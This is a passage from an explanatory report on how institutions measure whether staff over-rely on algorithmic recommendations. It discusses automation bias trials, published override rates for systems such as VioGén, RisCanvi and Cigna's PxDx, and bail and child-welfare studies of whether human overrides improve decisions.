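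The counts also show that the assumption in the two-office example can fail. Physicians changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, but the advice was wrong in only 17 of those cases. In the other six, the model had confirmed the right answer before they changed it.

Green's point that training does not remove automation bias appears to hold for language models too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted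 the advice.

Physicians who received some wrong recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received only correct ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only half of the first group's recommendations were wrong, so the effect on those cases could have been about twice as large.

However, the trial compared wrong advice with right advice, rather than with no advice. Some physicians may have scored lower only because they lacked correct advice, without being misled by the errors. Recording each physician's judgement before showing the advice would have separated the two effects.

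*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* compares participants with and without access to AI advice. When no money was at stake, those with access to mostly wrong advice answered more questions but got fewer right, so they must have given up some right answers they knew or could have worked out. When the researchers paid for accuracy, participants asked for advice less often and got more answers right. The stakes of a decision may matter as much as the quality of the advice.

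A trial in real clinics found less cause for concern. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that physicians did not copy the chatbot's output wholesale. But physicians could still have followed bad advice in a few cases even though the notes were similar overall, and the trial did not test how they responded to known errors.

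### Indirect signals of reliance

An office without first judgements or right answers can still look for signs that people are approving recommendations without reading them. Each sign has an innocent explanation too, so it can help managers choose which claims to examine but can't prove over-reliance.

The time a caseworker spends on a case doesn't show conclusively whether she read it. If she approves a 12-page claim after eight seconds, she probably hasn't read it, though she may have read it earlier that morning or discussed it with a colleague. A long time is also inconclusive, because the file may have stayed open while she answered the phone.

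Time spent after seeing the advice is especially hard to interpret. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, people who took twice as long over their first decision were 18% less likely to switch answers. Those who took twice as long over the second decision were 13% more likely to switch, but that result was not statistically significant. A quick final decision may therefore come from someone who considered the case carefully at the start and saw no reason to change her answer. The office should compare times for similar claims and measure the time before and after the advice separately.

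When a caseworker approves a recommendation to investigate, a log can show whether she first opened the tenancy agreement given as the reason for it, but not whether she read it. If she didn't open it, she may already have known what it contained from a previous claim, or the model's summary may have included everything she needed.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the evidence reported relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations reported relying on it more. An office should therefore log clicks on evidence separately from clicks on explanations. The cause may run in either direction, because people who already distrust the AI have more reason to check its evidence. Checking also offers limited protection against overreliance, since the physicians in the dermatology study examined every citation and still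 abandoned right answers.

**Differences between reviewers.** Two caseworkers who treat each kind of claim identically can still have different override rates if they handle different mixes of claims. Suppose both override 5% of "investigate" recommendations on employees' claims and 25% on claims from self-employed people, whose earnings are harder for the model to assess. A caseworker who reviews 80 of these recommendations for employees and 20 for self-employed people will override 9 of the 100, while a colleague with the opposite mix will override 21. Chance can also produce large gaps in small samples.

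The office can rule out this explanation by allocating claims at random or giving the same sample to several caseworkers. Any remaining difference would still not show who was right, because the caseworker with more overrides might be catching more errors or rejecting good advice.

### Inserting wrong recommendations

A more direct test is to give staff some recommendations that the office knows are wrong and count how many they override. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts such tests with checklists, which might cover only whether staff have had training or whether the system has a stop button. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) also calls for explicit tests of whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority to judge independently.

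*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment of this type by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
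|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, because the researchers simulated the AI system. The simulated system also had a 30% error rate over the last 40 mammograms. Staff who use a more accurate system would have less practice catching errors but better reason to trust it.

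Following a wrong recommendation in such a test may still be sensible if the claim is ambiguous and the model is right 95% of the time. An invented error may also be harder to spot than the model's usual mistakes, or so absurd that anyone would catch it. The benefits office should therefore use errors the model has actually made, on closed claims whose right answers the office has since established. It should choose the test claims so that wrong recommendations do not fall mainly on the hardest ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used a related safeguard by randomly assigning the position each human or AI adviser had to argue.

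A caseworker who rejected everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of wrong recommendations. The office should also include correct recommendations on similar claims and compare how often she follows each kind. If she follows 9 of 10 correct recommendations and 3 of 10 wrong ones, she is telling them apart. If she follows 3 of 10 in both groups, she catches just as many errors but shows no ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones.

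The test must not affect anyone's money. If a closed claim appears in a caseworker's normal queue, the software has to stop her decision from reaching the payment system. It should also mark the log entry as a test, so that nobody mistakes it for a real decision or counts it in the office's override rate.

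## Override rates found in real institutions

Published override rates range from under 1% in Polish job centres to more than 90% in some hospitals. A low rate sometimes means that the software is making the decisions, and a high one that staff ignore it. Critics often treat the rate alone as proof of this, but either rate can have other causes, and the public usually gets little other information.

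### Police risk scores in Spain

Spain's Interior Ministry has used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again. Police officers enter the case details, and the software assigns a risk level from "negligible" to "extreme", which helps determine how much protection she gets. By January 2020 the system had handled 600,000 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

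Police officers can change the risk level that Viogén assigns, but they keep it in 95% of cases, according to *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, by Eticas, a Spanish foundation that examines algorithms. Eticas concludes that the decision is "being left to an algorithm". The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, attributes about the same figure to Spanish officials.

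Eticas (2024) says it offered the ministry a free, confidential internal audit, which never took place. In 2021 it began an external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, which works with survivors of domestic violence. Because Eticas worked from outside the system, the 95% probably comes from the authorities rather than from its own count of police decisions. The number of decisions behind that figure can't be worked out from the 600,000 cases, because police assess many cases more than once. The figure also doesn't separate levels that officers raised from any they lowered, although a woman gets more protection at a higher level.

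Official data on repeat violence suggest a limit to what the officers' changes could achieve. According to The Star's article, about 14% of women whom VioGén rated low risk later reported further harm, or about 140 of every 1,000. If officers raised the level for 5% of those 1,000, or 50 women, at least 90 of the 140 would have stayed at low risk. This assumes that officers change low levels as often as others. The 90 ratings weren't necessarily wrong, since low risk doesn't mean no risk.

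The New York Times also found that in a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had a negligible or low score. These cases are alarming, but we can't tell how often low scores are wrong without knowing how many women were at each level. The cases also don't show whether the officers doubted those scores.

In 2025 the ministry introduced a new version, VioGén 2, which no longer has a negligible level.

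### Prison risk scores in Catalonia

Catalonia's prisons have used RisCanvi since about 2010 to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Prison professionals make the final assessment, which informs decisions on parole. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that their assessments seem to match the tool's in "the great majority" of cases. Eticas writes that people seem to accept the tool's evaluation by default. Both descriptions are too vague to give an override rate, since "the great majority" could mean 80% or 99%.

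Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, reports that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient than prison officials. Officials nearly always end up agreeing with it, so if they would be stricter on their own, the tool may be changing some of their judgements. Only judgements that officials made about the same prisoners before seeing the tool's result could confirm this.

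Checks of RisCanvi's accuracy suggest that it made errors officials needed to catch. Eticas cites a Catalan study of 410 prisoners given temporary release in 2010. Of those whom RisCanvi had rated a medium or high risk for violent offending, 42.7% did not reoffend. The audit firm Dribia later examined the justice ministry's data for 2015 to 2020 and found no "serious discriminatory biases" by age, gender or nationality (Euronews, 2024). However, RisCanvi failed to flag prisoners under 30 who had been violent in prison as likely to reoffend, and it underestimated the risk of self-harm among women and young people.

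An override rate also covers only prisoners with a current score. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 7,302 prisoners in Catalonia were involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022. Of these, 5,785 (79%) had no valid assessment at the time, either because staff had not yet done one or because it had expired after six months. For most of these prisoners, officials therefore had no current advice to follow or override.

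### Profiling unemployed people in Poland

Poland used its profiling tool from 2014 to 2019, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (2020). HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, reports that the tool put 2% of unemployed people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, which gave the least access to help. As noted earlier, counsellors changed fewer than 1% of profiles.

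Roughly 330 of every 1,000 unemployed people were in the third profile, and by this rough figure counsellors changed fewer than ten profiles of any kind. Even if every change had moved someone out of the third profile, at least 97% of the people in it would have stayed there. They had no right to appeal their profile, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point out, so the counsellor was an important safeguard. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group that studied statistics from 100 labour offices, called for a right of appeal.

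Confidence in the tool is unlikely to explain the low override rate. In an official evaluation cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. The rate doesn't measure how many people were in the wrong profile. To estimate that, a researcher would need each counsellor's assessment, made before the software produced its result, and some evidence of which kind of help later worked.

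Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Court, mainly because the government, rather than parliament, had decided which personal data the system used. The court agreed in 2018, and the government dropped profiling the following year.

### Medication alerts in hospitals

Doctors override most of the warnings they see in prescribing software. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order against the patient's record and shows an alert if, for example, the patient is allergic to the drug or already takes something that interacts with it. The doctor can change the order or dismiss the alert and continue. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46% and 96%.

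Researchers know more about these overrides than about those in Spain or Poland because experts can compare a dismissed alert with the patient's medical record. Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2018) did this at a large US teaching hospital in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*. Doctors dismissed 73% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Across all the types of alert that the researchers reviewed, about 60% of dismissals were appropriate, but the share varied enormously:

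| Reason for the alert | Dismissals that were appropriate |
|---|---|
| The patient already had the same or a similar drug | 98% |
| Allergy | 96.5% |
| The hospital preferred another drug | 82.5% |
| Another drug was safer at the patient's age | 26.4% |
| Another drug or dose was safer for the patient's kidneys | 2.2% |

Doctors were almost always right to dismiss alerts about duplicates and almost always wrong to dismiss those about kidney function. A hospital that tried to reduce all overrides equally would push doctors to accept useless warnings as well as important ones. It would do better to remove most of the duplicate alerts and find out why doctors reject the kidney warnings. Doctors may have learned to dismiss everything because they constantly see useless alerts.

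Inappropriate dismissals can harm patients. *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit* (Wong, Amato and colleagues, 2018) covers 2,448 dismissed alerts. Reviewers judged 82% of the dismissals appropriate. There were 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate dismissals, against 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Accepting the alerts might not have prevented all the extra injuries, because patients with complicated conditions may be both harder to prescribe for and more likely to be harmed.

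These studies examine alerts that doctors dismissed, so they mainly measure under-reliance. If a doctor gives up a suitable drug because of a mistaken warning, the case is not in the sample, because the doctor followed the alert. To measure over-reliance too, reviewers would need to judge a sample of orders that doctors changed or cancelled after an alert.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

The main published evidence on the US health insurer Cigna is how quickly its doctors worked. Its PxDx process, short for "procedure to diagnosis", compares the test or treatment on a bill with a list of diagnoses that justify it. Cigna pays automatically if the codes match and otherwise sends the claim to one of its own doctors. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal records that these doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average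 of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that doctors signed off the denials in batches without opening patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said 50 denials took about ten seconds.

An average calculated from batches is hard to interpret because a single click may cover dozens of claims. The number of denials is stronger evidence. ProPublica saw a company scorecard showing that one doctor had rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If the doctor worked eight hours every weekday and did nothing else, that would be about 330 hours, or ten seconds per claim. If the scorecard is accurate, the doctor cannot have examined the files individually. We can conclude this without knowing the doctor's first judgement or the correct answer for any claim.

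The speed does not show that the denials were wrong. ProPublica describes a patient whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, so successful appeals can't show how many of the other denials were mistakes.

Cigna says the reporting was "riddled with factual errors". It describes PxDx as simple code matching, without algorithms or AI, that covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It says the check doesn't deny anyone care because it takes place after treatment, that doctors who billed with the wrong code can resubmit the claim, and that most patients pay nothing extra. Cigna also says it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, and that its medical directors review those where the codes don't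 match.

The 94% figure adds information missing from ProPublica's report, but it does not measure the doctors' work. If the 300,000 denials were the other 6%, PxDx handled about 5 million claims in those two months and paid about 4.7 million without involving a doctor. Judging the doctors' oversight requires knowing how many of the mismatched claims they decided to pay, which neither Cigna nor ProPublica reports. If that number was close to zero, their review made almost no difference to the result.

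Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, and their complaint repeats the 1.2-second figure. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denies that allegation and that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admits using PxDx to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. Under the patients' insurance plans, a medical director was supposed to make such decisions. In March 2025 the judge rejected Cigna's argument that software could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). The judge had to assume at that stage that the patients' account was true, so the ruling doesn't establish what the doctors did.

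Missing records weakened the patients' case. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California removed three patients from the two claims about the use of PxDx. A Cigna medical officer had stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that no such letters existed for these three. The patients argued that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence to counter the officer's statement.

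The litigation continues. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the two remaining plaintiffs to apply to represent other patients in a class action, and one in March 2027 for the last written argument on that application. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut, and the two cases share witnesses.

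### How lenders monitor overrides of credit scores

US lenders and their regulators have monitored overrides for decades. A lender that uses credit scores usually sets a cut-off. Approving an applicant who scores below it is a low-side override, and rejecting one who meets it is a high-side override. *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation*, from the compliance company Asurity, also counts changes to the interest rate or fees proposed by the lender's algorithm as overrides.

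Lenders track low-side and high-side overrides separately because they carry different risks. Low-side overrides can lead to loans to borrowers who won't repay, while high-side overrides can turn away good customers. Either can conceal discrimination, for example if loan officers make exceptions for white applicants more often than for Black applicants with the same scores.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, told banks in a 1997 bulletin to review how overrides perform. If a scoring model deteriorated, a bank could change its cut-off or develop a new model. OCC examiners had found that some banks' information systems were too poor to track their models properly.

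A bank can compare the default rate of people approved through low-side overrides with that of borrowers who scored just above the cut-off. Suppose 8% of the borrowers just above the cut-off default. If only 6% of the people approved through overrides default, the loan officers are choosing well and may know something the model misses. If 20% default, these overrides are costing the bank money. The same test doesn't work for high-side overrides because a rejected applicant has no loan to repay.

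BankersOnline, a trade website, describes an unofficial guideline under which examiners look for possible discrimination if a lender overrides more than 10% of its scores. The site warns that the figure does not appear in the written examination procedures and could change. A limit on the overall rate can miss a high rate in one direction. If a bank approves 480 of 4,000 applicants with low scores and rejects 120 of 6,000 with high ones, its overall override rate is 6%, but its rate for low scorers is 12%.

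Comparing override rates between banks is harder still. FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), from the agency that insures US bank deposits, notes that banks give scores different weight and use them at different points in the lending process. A bank that uses scores only to screen out the weakest applicants could record far fewer overrides than one that consults them for every final decision. None of these checks would catch the hidden overrides described earlier, in which loan officers alter an applicant's details until the score passes.

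### What the rates support

| System | Published evidence | What it supports | Missing field that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén | Officers keep 95% of risk levels | Officers seldom change a level | The officer's own judgement before seeing the level |
| RisCanvi | Assessments match in "the great majority" of cases | Officials usually agree with the tool | The officials' first judgements, with an exact count of changes |
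| Polish profiling | Counsellors changed fewer than 1% of profiles | Overrides moved at most 3% of people out of the third profile | The counsellor's own assessment |
| Medication alerts | Doctors dismiss 46% to 96% of alerts | Many alerts are unhelpful, but some dismissals are mistakes | Whether the alerts that doctors accepted were right |
| PxDx | Over 300,000 denials, at an average of 1.2 seconds | Doctors did not examine the files individually, if the records are accurate | The number of mismatched claims that doctors paid |
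| Credit scores | An unofficial 10% guideline | A higher rate is a reason to investigate | Whether rejected applicants would have repaid |

None of the first three rates shows how far staff relied on the software, since agreement is not reliance.

The police and hospital override rates also differ partly because they are counted differently. VioGén produces a risk level for every case, whereas prescribing software usually issues an alert only when it detects a problem. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) counted 157,483 alerts on about 2 million drug orders. Doctors overrode 82,889 of the alerts, or 53%. Counting every order without an alert as a recommendation to proceed that the doctor followed would have given an override rate of about 4%, slightly below VioGén's 5%.

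## Whether overrides improve decisions

An override improves a decision if the person's choice turns out better than the recommendation would have. To check this, an organisation has to link each decision record to what happened afterwards, but in many cases the outcome it needs cannot be observed. A court can find out whether a released defendant reoffends, but not whether a detained defendant would have reoffended if released. Researchers have mostly dealt with this by using chance differences between cases, such as those created by a court's shift rota or a software fault.

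### Joining decisions to outcomes

The outcome of a decision is often recorded in another organisation's database. For *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied parole in the US state of Georgia by matching the parole department's records to the state's criminal history records. They had to leave out about 8% of the people, in some cases because no identifier linked the two sets of records.

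The two databases also have to use the same unit. In Kentucky's court data, one case can contain several charges and several bail decisions, and one interview with a defendant can cover several cases. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) kept only interviews about a single case, and only the first bail decision in each case. Without a rule like that, a researcher could blame one judge for an arrest that followed another judge's decision.

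The decision records must also still exist when the outcomes arrive, and Assamidanov and Powell counted new arrests over three years.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose a judge decides whether to release 100 defendants before trial. An algorithm recommends releasing 80 of them and detaining 20. The judge also releases 80, but not the same 80.

| Algorithm's recommendation | Judge's decision | Defendants | Reoffended before trial |
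|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 70 | 7 |
| Detain | Release | 10 | 3 |
| Release | Detain | 10 | Unknown |
| Detain | Detain | 10 | Unknown |

Ten of the 80 people the judge released reoffended. The algorithm alone would have released the 70 people in the first row and the ten in the third. Seven of the 70 reoffended, but nobody can know whether the other ten would have, because they were in jail. The algorithm's total could therefore have been anywhere from 7 to 17. The judge's overrides reduced reoffending if more than three of those ten would have reoffended, increased it if fewer than three would have, and made no difference to the total if exactly three would have.

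This is the problem of selective labels, in which an outcome is visible only for cases decided one way. One in ten of the first group reoffended, but that rate may not apply to the ten detained people, even if they look similar on paper, because the judge picked them out for some reason. They may have been much more dangerous than their scores indicated if their files mentioned threats to witnesses, but perhaps not if the judge just disliked their manner. A bigger log doesn't help, because every extra detained defendant adds another unknown outcome.

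The benefits office has the same gap. It can assess the 60 overrides in which a caseworker investigated a claim that the model had marked "pay", because the investigation shows whether she was right. In the other 240, the caseworker paid a claim marked "investigate". Nobody investigates those claims after that, so the office can't assess the overrides unless it finds out some other way whether the claims were valid.

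### Ninety per cent of bail judges did worse than the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated the missing outcomes for a bail court in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, for the risks of missing a court date and of a new arrest. About 16% of cases had a new-arrest score of 6, which produced a recommendation to detain. The judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain, 12% of the recommendations to release, and 18% of all recommendations.

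This court is unusually well suited to studying whether overrides improve decisions. By law, its judges may consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new offence, so there is an agreed measure of a good decision. The judges also generally decided from the written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The researchers collected copies of the reports, so they knew most of what each judge had seen.

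The method relies on the court's rota. The court ran day and night and the judges took turns, so people arrested at the same time and place got a judge more or less by chance. Over many cases, each judge therefore dealt with about equally risky defendants, yet the judges' release rates ranged from just above 70% to over 95%. Lenient judges released many people whom a strict judge would have detained, and the behaviour of those released shows what the strict judge's detainees might have done.

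If a judge released everyone, no outcomes would be missing. Few judges release nearly everyone, so Angelova and colleagues estimate what would happen if one did. In the small example, the algorithm would release 80 people. Suppose that among defendants like these, one judge releases 70%, and 8% of those released reoffend. For a second judge the figures are 80% and 9%, and for a third they are 90% and 10%. A straight line through the three points reaches 11% at a release rate of 100%, so about nine of the 80 would have reoffended if all had been released. Seven of those nine are already known, which leaves about two among the ten people whom the judge in the example detained. The same judge released ten people whom the algorithm would have detained, and three of them reoffended. The overrides therefore led to about one more person reoffending than if the judge had followed the algorithm.

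The full calculation has three steps:

1. Take all defendants with risk scores at or below some cut-off, plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released, and extend the line to 100%. This gives the misconduct rate the algorithm would have had if it released everyone up to that cut-off.
2. Repeat this for other cut-offs, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at any release rate between about 70% and 100%.
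3. Compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

**Effect of a judge's overrides = misconduct rate among people the judge released − estimated rate if the algorithm had released the same share**

The last step separates a judge's strictness from their skill. A judge who agrees with the algorithm about who is most dangerous, but wants to detain more people than its designers did, will override it often and still have an effect of zero. The effect is positive only if a judge makes worse choices about whom to release than the algorithm would have made.

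| Who chooses which defendants to release | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|
| The judges, with the algorithm's advice | 15.9% |
| Chance | 14.7% |
| The algorithm alone, at the judges' release rates | About 13.5% |

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. They also estimate that nearly 70% did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. The 70% estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points compared with 6 for the 90% estimate, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all.

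The chance figure is the estimated average for all defendants, so the table also implies that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate. But the rate covers only people who were free, and the number of incidents would have risen. The judges released 83% of defendants, so about 13 of every 100 people arrested went on to miss court or face a new arrest. With everyone released, it would have been nearly 15. But Angelova and colleagues estimate that about 1,950 more people a year would have stayed out of jail, which would have been worth about $58 million in earnings and government benefits.

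Even with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to rely on. But the differences persist. A judge whose estimate was one percentage point worse than the algorithm's in the first half of the data was, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half.

### What the bail result assumes

Without the rota, the data would show only that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm was between 0% and 98%, because none or all of the detained defendants might have offended if released. The estimate of 90% comes from the assumptions that narrow this range.

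The result assumes that judges were assigned to defendants at random. The researchers checked that each judge's defendants were similar on every characteristic in the data, after adjusting for shift and time. The result also assumes that the line stays roughly straight beyond the most lenient judges. Fitting a curve instead put the average misconduct rate for all defendants at 13.5% rather than 14.7% and changed the main result little. In a more cautious version, the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made best-case and worst-case assumptions about everyone else. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

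The method also assumes that judges were trying only to prevent misconduct. A judge who cared far more about violence than about missed court dates could look unskilled because her aim was different. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests, then weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. On the weighted measure, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. In every group of defendants they examined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, the share was at least 74%.

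Two weaknesses of the study are harder to test. An arrest is not proof of an offence, so if police arrest some groups more readily than others, the algorithm learned that pattern and the study counts it as correct for predicting the same pattern. The study also counts people as detained if they stayed in jail because they could not pay bail. If a judge set an amount she wrongly expected the defendant to be able to pay, the data record an override she did not intend.

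The study also compares the algorithm alone with judges who had seen its advice. It doesn't measure how the same judges would have decided without any advice, so a court can't use it to determine whether buying the tool was a mistake. The working paper had not been peer reviewed, but the journal version, which Angelova and colleagues published in 2025, reports the same 90% figure.

### What the better judges did differently

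The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for people with similar scores, ages and criminal records. Experience, gender, race, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict who did well. The only significant difference was that former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

Angelova and colleagues think the difference between the better and weaker judges comes from how they used information the algorithm did not have, such as the details of the charge or a note about mental illness. To test this, they built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, so whatever else they considered was helping, but the weaker judges did worse than theirs.

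The weaker judges more often detained people with no telephone number or with an address in another state, although neither detail helps much in predicting risk. They also more often released people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which are useful for predicting it. They reacted to irrelevant news as well. After a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the weaker judges' release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, with no detectable drop in misconduct, while the better judges' rates hardly changed. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the weaker ones put more weight on defendants' race, and the better ones on mental health, addiction and money.

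The researchers call this evidence suggestive, and their grouping of judges is imprecise. They put a judge in the better group if the estimated probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so some judges in that group probably did worse than it. But on average, the group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the other group's was 3.5 points above it.

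The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for people who looked similar on paper. The difference between them lay in the rest of the report, so a log that kept only the algorithm's inputs, the recommendation and the decision would have missed it.

### A fault that displayed the wrong scores

A software error made possible the child welfare study that Green cited against his own thesis. Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. From August 2016, a tool gave them a score from 1 to 20, calculated from government records about the family. If the score for the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was 18 or higher, the software flagged the call, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

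For more than a year, some of the scores were wrong because database queries sometimes returned zeros in place of real values. The calculation might therefore omit a parent's criminal record or a family's earlier contact with the service. The county had stored the scores it displayed and could later calculate the correct ones. Neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce the fault, so if the software had kept only the underlying data, nobody could have worked out what the staff had seen.

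*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed and true scores for 11,802 calls and found that workers did not follow the displayed score blindly. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. If they had relied on the displayed score alone, the two rates would have been equal. Workers also investigated 66% of all calls that displayed a flag, but 57% of those that should not have had one.

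The investigations suggest that many of these choices were sound. When workers investigated calls whose displayed score of 11 to 15 was too low, the county offered services to more than half of the families, compared with 15% for other calls in that range. Selective labels limit this check too, because nobody visited the families whose calls the workers closed. The outcome is also another official's judgement about the family, not an independent fact.

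The workers may not have noticed anything wrong with the scores. They heard the call and could still look up the correct records in the county's database. Many had done the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who had never worked without the score would do as well, but their data can't answer that.

### The follow-up on errors and disparities

A later paper by the same three researchers, with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova), reanalysed the calls and is more cautious. The fault depended partly on features of the case, so calls with scores that were too low may have been riskier in ways that the worker could hear on the telephone. Most of the errors were also small, which makes this a fairly mild test.

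Workers clearly avoided missing serious cases whose scores were too low. The evidence on scores that were too high is weaker, because only 41 calls displayed a flag they should not have had. Workers seemed to investigate these calls more often than similar calls without a flag, and the investigations seemed to lead to services less often. Neither result was statistically firm, but both suggest automation bias when overriding required a supervisor's approval.

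The follow-up also examines how the workers' discretion affected racial and economic gaps. It compares their decisions before and after the tool arrived with what would have happened if the county had investigated the same number of calls, chosen only by highest displayed score.

| Calls investigated | Before the tool | Workers with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one Black child | 68% | 62% | 66% |
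| No Black child | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Poorer neighbourhood | 66% | 58% | 65% |
| Other neighbourhood | 61% | 57% | 54% |

The racial gap was nine percentage points both before and after the tool was introduced, but it would have been 15 points if the tool alone had made the decisions. The gap between poorer and other neighbourhoods was one point when workers used the tool, and would have been 11 points under the tool alone. In Kentucky, by contrast, earlier research cited by Fogliato and colleagues found that judges' overrides helped to widen the racial gap.

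The Allegheny workers narrowed the gap while giving the score similar weight for Black and white children and combining it with other information. At the same risk score, however, they were more likely to investigate a call about a Black child, with or without the tool. The "tool alone" column uses the displayed scores, including the faulty ones, so a working version of the tool might have produced different gaps. The smaller gap also doesn't show that the workers chose the right families to investigate, because that depends on what happened to the children whose calls they did not investigate.

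### What a recommendation does apart from its prediction

In both of these studies, the software gave staff a prediction and a recommended action. Albright's study of Kentucky separates the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. Before June 2011, the state's bail judges could already hear whether a defendant's risk level was low, moderate or high. A new law then recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The method of calculating risk stayed the same, so if judges used the tool only for its information, the recommendation should not have changed their decisions.

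Albright compared low-risk and moderate-risk cases, for which the law introduced a recommendation, with high-risk cases, for which it did not. Among about 131,000 cases, decisions to release without money bail rose by about 50% in the first group relative to the second. But the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the increase might have come from judges hearing the risk level for the first time.

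Kentucky's data do not record what the pretrial officer told the judge by telephone, so Albright had to estimate how often judges had used the risk level before the law, which she could have counted from a log of those calls. She looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. She compared the size of the jump in decisions there before and after the law, and inferred that judges had already been using the level in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, she estimates the effect of the recommendation itself at 30% to 40% for cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

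As a further check, she looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. A judge can easily see without software that such people are low risk, but release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points for them too.

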